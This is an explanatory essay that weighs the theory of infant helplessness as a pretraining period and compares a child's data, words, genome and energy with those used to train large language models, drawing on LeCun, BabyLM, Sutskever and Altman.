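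Infants know very few words before eight months, so they can't learn much from labels. They also can't move about, which limits what they can learn from the rewards that follow large movements. But they take in plenty through their senses, and Cusack and colleagues propose that they learn patterns in this input without labels or rewards. The resulting representations are "not yet connected to outputs", so the learning hardly shows in a baby's behaviour. Walking and talking can then develop quickly because they build on this learning.

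They give two main reasons from machine learning why waiting might help. The first is that a large network trained on one task straight away tends to memorise its examples and then does badly with new ones. Larger networks therefore gain more from pretraining, and humans have large brains. The second is that a simulated body trained only to walk has to start again to learn another movement, whereas one that first learns by watching adapts more easily. The earlier experiments with virtual chicks fit this idea, since networks that controlled a body learned less than those that only watched.

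Cusack and colleagues also cite evidence that species with longer helpless periods are more intelligent as adults. But this evidence doesn't favor their proposal over Piantadosi and Kidd's, and large brains could explain both the longer helplessness and the higher intelligence.

The proposal makes several predictions:

- Brain systems for classifying things and choosing actions should come into use only after the helpless period.
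- The brain's responses should at first resemble those of self-supervised networks, and later those of networks trained with labels.
- Infants should learn about objects and places at least as quickly as about people.
- Animals that are helpless for longer should form representations that support the skills particular to their species.

Some evidence already counts against the first prediction. Cusack and colleagues themselves review evidence that visual attention engages the prefrontal cortex early in the first year, and that damage around birth to the networks for executive control slows the learning of movement. The third prediction is unresolved. Yan and colleagues found responses to faces before responses to places, but young babies also see many faces, and O'Doherty and colleagues did not include faces in their pictures.

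The last prediction is hard to test with existing data. Macaques are helpless for a much shorter time than humans, yet their visual cortex sorts pictures in a similar way. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for differences in visual skills that only humans have.

In Gopnik's theory of childhood, as in the pretraining proposal, early learning is useful later, but the theory does not predict a change in the kind of learning when helplessness ends. It also covers the many years of childhood after a baby can walk and talk, which the pretraining proposal is not meant to explain.

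Trinity College Dublin's announcement, *Babies use ‘helpless’ infant period to learn powerful foundation models* (2024), likened babies to ChatGPT. The paper is more cautious, and one open question it lists is to what extent babies are helpless simply because their bodies can't yet do more.

### Babies who already act

Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu replied in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents* (2025) that newborns already act towards goals. Within weeks of birth, babies learn from rewards and cry in ways that bring a caregiver. Between two and five months, they start to make sounds to get an answer, and the answers help them learn the sounds of speech.

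Zettersten and colleagues also argue that learning to see and learning to act can't be separated into stages. Their best example is a 2005 experiment in which Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds mittens that stuck to toys, which let them pick things up before they could grasp. After a few minutes of this, the babies were more likely to notice when another person reached for a different toy, so their own actions had changed what they understood from watching. Language also begins to influence how infants group things when they are three or four months old, well before Cusack and colleagues think labels start to matter.

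These findings count against a strict division between a watching stage and an acting stage, but they do not show how much early learning depends on action. A three-month-old might learn about other people's reaching from its own movements and still learn what cats look like mainly by watching.

The third objection is that babies who walk earlier tend to talk earlier too. If a long helpless period improves later learning, early walkers have had less pretraining and should learn less well later. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because good health or fast development could make both walking and talking start early. Cusack and colleagues also say that walking and talking begin when self-supervised learning is complete, so a baby who learned faster might finish sooner and do both early. If the proposal allows for that, differences in walking age cannot easily test it. A better test would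 give randomly chosen babies extra practice at moving and follow how they learn to recognise things and use words.

Zettersten and colleagues also point out that babies have many useful behaviours, such as turning towards the breast and smiling at people. But this is partly a dispute about the word "helpless", since a baby who can summon an adult still can't feed itself.

Cusack and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer. They noted in their original paper that infants are active and that curiosity shapes what they learn, but left this for future work. Their proposal would be easier to defend if they claimed only that much of an infant's learning does not depend on action, and dropped the claim that the representations are at first disconnected from behaviour.

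### Late control by the cortex

Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements, which might seem to support Cusack and colleagues. In their reply to critics, Blumberg and Adolph say the motor cortex starts to control movement at six months or later. Electrically stimulating this area produces no movement in young rats, cats or macaques, then starts to produce movement at a similar stage of brain development in all three. In kittens, it worked at about 5 per cent of the places tested before two months of age and at about two-thirds by three months.

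In babies, researchers can instead apply a magnetic pulse through the scalp. Blumberg and Adolph report in their reply that in newborns the pulse sends signals to the arm muscles without moving the arm, although they had written in their first article that it produced movement. The age at which the cortex takes control of the eyes is even less certain, because they found no stimulation studies of eye movements in any young animal. Their critics think that the cortex gains influence gradually, starting before birth.

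If Blumberg and Adolph are right, the cortex has months to take in information before it controls movement. But much of that information comes from the baby's own movements. A young rat's limbs and whiskers twitch hundreds of thousands of times a day during sleep. The brainstem produces the twitches, and the motor cortex responds to the sensations that follow. From these sensations, the motor cortex forms a map of the body that it later uses to control movement.

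This partly supports both sides of the dispute. The cortex seems to learn before it can act, as Cusack and colleagues suggest, but it does not learn only by watching. Zettersten and colleagues are right that newborns' movements contribute too. However, they rely partly on a review that links active learning in infancy to the prefrontal cortex, and Blumberg and Adolph see no evidence that a newborn's prefrontal cortex can influence where the baby looks. The brainstem could still support simple goals, such as finding the breast.

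Late control of movement also suggests a simpler explanation for helplessness. A newborn's brain may be fairly mature overall while the parts that control movement are not. Gómez-Robles and colleagues cite evidence that a mammal's brain size accurately predicts when it starts to walk, and that humans fit the pattern. So babies may walk late because large brains take a long time to develop. They could still learn a great deal in that time, but the learning would be a benefit of the delay and not necessarily the reason for it.

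### Dependence on other people

Helplessness also ensures that a baby spends its first months with other people. In *Why Human Babies Evolved to Be So Dependent*, an interview published by Neuroscience News, the psychologist Stuart Hammond describes a 2026 paper he wrote with Nicole Torrance and Audrey-Ann Deneault. They argue that humans are unusual in being born with good senses but weak control of movement. A baby can follow what people do but needs them for almost everything, so it develops through relationships with the people who care for it. Hammond suggests this may be one reason morality reliably appears in humans.

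The combination may be less distinctive than they think, because newborn chimpanzees and humans behave similarly in most tests. But it lasts longer in humans, and the Romanian studies leave little doubt that a baby's relationships with caregivers affect later development. Zettersten and colleagues suggest that a long period of dependence gives children time to learn social skills, which could be as good a reason for it as learning to see.

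But even if babies benefit from dependence, it may not have evolved for that purpose. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* points out that natural selection would favour earlier birth as a way to improve adult cognition only if the benefits of extra time outside the womb outweighed the costs. A baby in the womb is warm, fed and fairly safe, while a newborn can starve, catch infections or be dropped.

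## Comparing a child's data, energy and years with a language model's

Cusack and colleagues compared how babies and foundation models learn, but most public arguments compare how many bytes, words, years or kilowatt-hours each uses. These figures measure the resources used in learning, which are easy to confuse with ability. A child may learn from much less, but that does not make the models less able. As of late 2026, the best language models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. They can also recall far more facts than any person.

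### LeCun's four-year-old

The best-known comparison comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the convolutional network who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put a four-year-old's visual data at 50 times that of a large language model. He assumed that the child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds, and that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them, each carrying 10 bytes a second. (A byte is 8 bits.) That is 20 megabytes a second, so the child's total is

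5.76 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LeCun assumed 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each for the model, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. At 20 megabytes a second, a child would take in that much in about 300 hours.

LeCun (2025) used quite different figures, and LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, repeated them.

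| | March 2024 | September 2025 and April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate per optic fibre | 10 bytes a second | 1 byte a second |
| Child's total by age four | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Model's training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Model's total | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's total ÷ model's total | 58 | 1.3 |

The ratio fell by a factor of 45. The lower fibre rate accounts for a factor of 10, the extra text for 3 and the extra byte per token for 1.5. On the 2026 slide, the child has still seen more data, but that depends on how the text is stored. An English token is about four characters long, so at one byte per character, 30 trillion tokens take up 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the child's total. In Paris in 2026, LeCun put both totals at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old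 has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

LeCun uses the comparison to argue that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as calling today's systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He could still be right even with equal data totals, but his argument would have to rest on the kind of data a child gets rather than the amount.

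### What the optic nerve carries

The newer fibre rate agrees well with measurements. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times. To find how much information each cell carried, they subtracted the variation between repeats, which was noise, from the total variety of the cell's signals. Cells averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on their type, or about 875,000 bits a second for the whole eye.

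A human eye has about ten times as many ganglion cells as a guinea pig's. If the cells work at the same rates in both species, each human eye sends about 8.75 million bits a second, which Live Science rounds to 10 million. The unrounded figure equals 1.1 bytes a second per fibre, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes for two eyes over four years.

LeCun's older rate is closer to the maximum the nerve could carry. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates this maximum at 100 million bits a second for one eye, assuming that very strong stimuli make each of a million fibres fire 50 times a second, at 2 bits per firing. But in the guinea pig recordings, natural scenes made the cells fire only 3 to 10 times a second on average.

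Even the measured rate probably overstates what a child receives. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as independent, although neighbouring cells partly repeat each other and a child's two eyes see nearly the same scene. *The restless brain* gives much lower figures, with a million bits a second leaving the retina and only 10,000 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. The figure for the cortex seems too low. Zheng and Meister divide the primary visual cortex into 10,000 modules of about 100,000 cells each, and put the rate of a single cortical cell at about 10 bits a second. If the whole cortex received 10,000 bits a second, each module would get one bit a second, about a tenth of the rate they give for one cell.

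The lowest count comes from behaviour. An expert typist produces about 10 characters a second, and each character of English carries only about 1 bit, because a reader can largely predict it from what came before, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in many other activities. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and the highest rates in their survey, for reading and recognising objects, are below 50 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that such figures count only choices that affect the task, such as which key the typist presses but not how hard.

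| What is counted | Bits per second | Child's total by age four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most that two optic nerves could carry (Zheng and Meister) | 200 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Measured with natural scenes, scaled to humans (Koch and colleagues) | 17.5 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes |
| Reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ bytes |
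| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7.2 × 10⁷ bytes |

The totals differ by a factor of 20 million. If we use the last row, we should also count the model's text at 1 bit per character, which comes to about 1.5 × 10¹³ bytes. The model then has about 200,000 times as much data as the child.

That is probably unfair to the child, because the 10 bits are what adults can deliberately use, and a baby's brain might learn a great deal more without any visible sign. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, which saw only lines within about 20 degrees of the vertical, while a normal kitten sees all 180 degrees. Learning this restriction perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes take equally few bits to learn, since they are much the same in every part of the visual field. This is a good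 argument about lines and colours, but a child also learns what its mother, its house and a few hundred other things look like, which can't be learned from overall statistics.

### Why bytes are a poor measure

Koch and colleagues found that a cell's information rate depended on its type and barely on which film they showed. An hour in a busy street and an hour in a familiar kitchen would therefore give about the same count of bytes.

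Text and sight also differ in how much a learner can get from each byte. When LeCun made his argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, in *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman objected that language is already compressed, because it contains what people have learned from the world. LeCun answered that the world is much richer than anything language can express. Both points seem right, since a reader can learn the boiling point of water from a sentence instead of an experiment, but a toddler can't learn to climb stairs from a description.

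We also cannot correct for this by compressing both kinds of data and counting what is left, because a self-supervised learner depends on redundancy. It can predict a hidden part of its input only if the rest gives some clue to it. It would learn nothing from data with no redundancy, which would look like random noise.

LeCun's own work gives another reason to doubt that the volume of data is what matters. According to his 2026 slides, the video model V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. It still cannot do most of what a four-year-old can. If hours of seeing were the main limit, machines would already understand the physical world better than children do.

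Children born blind miss nearly all of the 10¹⁴ bytes in LeCun's count, yet if they have no other disability they generally learn to talk and reason as well as other people. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind three-year-old who had a sensible meaning for "look". When told to look up, she reached upwards with her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. Blind children still learn from the physical world, as LeCun says people must, through touch, hearing and movement.

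### Counting words

Counting words avoids some of these problems because it puts both totals in the same unit. At the rate estimated from the First 1,000 Days recordings, a child hears about 10 million words a year. Other estimates are lower, and researchers often take 100 million as the total by the age of 13. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay that criticises language models, reaches 105 million by the age of four by assuming that somebody talks at 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day. The essay calls this estimate "ludicrously high", and its daily total is about two and a half times that from the recordings.

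Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three words to every four tokens, that is about 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard. LeCun uses a figure of 20 trillion words and calculates that a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read them.

The child may receive slightly more data than the model in bytes, but the model receives roughly 100,000 times as many words. Neither figure measures sample efficiency, because the two learners don't end up with the same abilities. The model's text covers dozens of languages, several programming languages, law and organic chemistry. To compare efficiency, we need to know how much text a model requires to match a child's knowledge of language.

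### Models on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, was designed to answer this question. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The organisers supply text that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs in the garden bark" and "The dogs in the garden barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. People agree with the test's answers about 89 per cent of the time. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, scored about 85 per cent after training on 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 2 scored about 84 per cent after training on 2 trillion tokens.

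The same Norwegian researchers won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored about 86 per cent on BLiMP with 100 million words and 81 per cent with 10 million. The organisers adopted it as a baseline for the 2025 competition. Most of the 110,000-fold gap is therefore unnecessary for learning English grammar.

These models are much weaker in other ways. GPT-BERT scored only about 58 per cent, where guessing would again get 50, on a test of basic knowledge about the world, such as which of two events is plausible in a given situation. Llama 2 also did clearly better than ELC-BERT on tests of understanding. No model trained on 100 million words can hold a conversation as a six-year-old does, although the six-year-old has heard fewer words than that.

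The early winners also went through their training text hundreds of times. Since 2025 the rules have allowed only ten passes, which makes the comparison with a child fairer. But the models still receive written text with spaces between the words, and much of it is material no toddler hears.

In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank suggested several reasons why children need so much less language than language models do. Children may start with some knowledge of objects, people and events, connect words to what they see and touch, or benefit from talking with people who respond to them. Part of the gap may also come from the tests, since psychologists test toddlers with simple games, while engineers often give models long exam questions.

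The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Sight cannot be the main one, because blind children learn to talk without it. In the 2024 BabyLM competition, entrants could train on pictures as well as text, but none beat the organisers' baselines. That result is better evidence about current methods than about the usefulness of pictures, since Frank's later work showed that models learn nouns from infant recordings much better if they already process images well.

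The idea that responsive conversation helps children learn has better support, because the babies who heard Mandarin learned its sounds only from people in the room. However, the Tseltal children heard very little speech addressed to them and still began to talk at the usual age. The behaviour of newly hatched chicks is consistent with an inborn head start, but no experiment has measured how many fewer words a child would need to hear because of one. All four explanations could be partly right.

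### Sutskever's five-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the gap shows that machine learning is missing something. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He was excited about cars when he was five, and he is fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive. Yet a five-year-old spends most of its time at home and sees little varied data.

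Recordings and tests of children partly support his view. Young children see a few things repeatedly, and the youngest in the experiment by Huber and colleagues recognised cars nearly as well as adults did. But they did badly with clocks, so a child's skill with cars may not be typical of how well it recognises other objects.

A child who loves cars may also have more data about cars than Sutskever supposes. ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures in each category. A child who sees 20 cars a day reaches that number in about nine weeks, and sees each car from many angles as it moves.

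Recognising a car is also only a small part of driving. In 2011 John Wann and colleagues found that primary-school children could not reliably tell that a car was approaching if it was travelling faster than about 20 miles an hour, whereas adults could at much higher speeds. A five-year-old's vision is probably not good enough for driving.

Sutskever accepts that evolution might explain how well children see, because our ancestors needed good vision for hundreds of millions of years. But he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning, not just a better starting point for particular skills.

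Natural selection did not prepare anyone for programming, but a new skill can draw on old abilities. In 2009 Véronique Izard and colleagues played newborns strings of 4 or 12 sounds, and the babies looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. Reading is as recent as mathematics, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that it takes over a part of the visual cortex that would otherwise respond to faces and objects. People have also shaped mathematics and programming languages to suit human minds, and teachers have had generations to work out the best order to teach them in.

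Quick learners have usually had a long preparation too. Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to one who does nearly as well after 100 hours and has the better career. But the second student has probably spent about 12,000 hours at school. Likewise, LeCun's 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 17 years seeing, moving and riding in cars. If we don't count those years, we shouldn't count a model's pretraining either, and large language models would then be very quick learners, because they can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

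Patel and Sutskever both assume that models are better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding. They disagree with other researchers about how models acquired these abilities. Sutskever's complaint that a model would fix one bug by bringing back another looks outdated, given what models can now do with software. His broader point is better supported, since models still need vastly more text than people do, and BabyLM has closed the gap only for grammar. That is reasonable evidence that people learn more from each example, but his argument does not show that evolution has no part in this, because natural selection could also have produced the better general learning method.

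### Evolution as a kind of pretraining

Some people reply that a child's pretraining took place over billions of years of evolution, and that childhood only adapts the result. Patel asked Sutskever about this view and the alternative that the first 13 to 18 years of life are the pretraining. Sutskever thought both were somewhat similar to pretraining. He added that a 15-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but has a deeper understanding of what they do know.

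What evolution can hand down has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, each of four possible kinds, which makes 2 bits per base:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes.

Zheng and Meister treat this as an upper limit, since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. They estimate that recording the strength of every connection in an adult brain would take about 50 terabytes, some 60,000 times as much data as the genome holds. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, or about a thousand times as much as the genome.

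A genome therefore cannot contain anything like a list of trained weights. It is more like the program engineers write before training starts, which specifies the network's design and learning rule. That program is also small, but it has a large effect on learning, as was clear when the designers of the Zero-shot World Model changed which parts of the video the model received. Turing's child program would have had the same role.

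A small genome can still supply useful expectations. The chicken genome is about a third the size of ours, yet chicks seem to hatch with some expectations about hidden objects. Sutskever suggests that evolution may also have given people a simple sense of how well they are doing. A learner driver, for example, notices at once that a turn went badly, without being told. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. One case recalled from memory is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible because a few built-in preferences would take up little of the genome and could guide learning in almost any situation.

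The differences between humans and chimpanzees are smaller still. About 35 million single letters of DNA differ, and a list of them would fit in roughly 40 megabytes. Most of these differences probably do nothing. If some of the rest explain why humans can learn mathematics and chimpanzees can't, the improvement must be fairly compact, which favours Sutskever's idea of a better general method. But the improvement could equally be a larger brain that grows for longer, together with a language for passing on what others have found out.

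Evolution is therefore partly comparable to pretraining, since both come before an individual's own learning and make it faster. But pretraining also teaches a model many particular facts, such as the capital of France, which babies are not born knowing.

### Altman's twenty years of food

At a summit in India in February 2026, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about the electricity that AI uses. He replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, according to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

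A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day contains 2.3 kilowatt-hours. Over 20 years that comes to

2.32 × 365 × 20 ≈ 17,000 kilowatt-hours,

or 17 megawatt-hours. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 3.5 of them. The table sets these figures beside two training runs. Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, published the estimate for GPT-3 in 2021. The figure for Llama 3.1 comes from Meta's report that the largest model took 30.84 million processor-hours, at up to 700 watts per processor.

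| | Megawatt-hours |
| --- | --- |
| One brain for 20 years | 3.5 |
| One person's food for 20 years | 17 |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | About 1,300 |
| All the energy an average American uses in 20 years | About 1,600 |
| Training the largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) | About 21,600 |

Training the Llama model took as much energy as about 1,270 people get from food in 20 years, or as about 6,200 brains use in that time. The figure leaves out cooling and failed experiments, but it may overstate the processors' energy use, since they may not always have drawn full power. Companies rarely publish such details about their newest models.

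The result depends heavily on which energy we count. Farming, transport and cooking use several times as much energy as the food contains, at least in rich countries. If we include homes, cars and everything else, the Llama training run used as much energy as raising only 13 or 14 Americans. That comparison somewhat favours the model, because the American total includes fuel energy that power stations lose as heat, while the training figure counts only electricity.

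Twenty years is a fair estimate of how long a forager takes to produce as much food as they eat, but people learn a great deal long before that and keep learning afterwards. Food also builds and runs the body, and parents would feed their children even if the children never learned to answer questions. Altman's comparison counts all the food and time that go into a life as training.

He also included the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived on the human side of the comparison. If we count that evolution for a human, we have to count it for the model too, because people wrote its training text and designed its processors.

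Altman said the fair test was the energy needed to answer a question once training is over, and that AI had "probably" caught up already. In 2025 he said a ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses that much in about a minute, and a whole body in about 13 seconds. If the figure is right, Altman's claim is plausible for any question that would take a person more than a minute of thought. But Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that the figure predates GPT-5 and that consumption varies with the task. A model that works on a program for hours will use far more.

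The comparison with a single person leaves out the strongest point in Altman's favour, which is that a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has computers for, while every child has to start again. Spread over 100 million users, the energy for the Llama training run comes to about 0.2 kilowatt-hours each, or roughly two hours' worth of an adult's food. Divided among 100,000 users, the 11 trillion words of training data come to 110 million each, about as many as one child hears by the age of 13. Copying makes such inefficient learning practical, but the model still needed all 11 trillion words in training.
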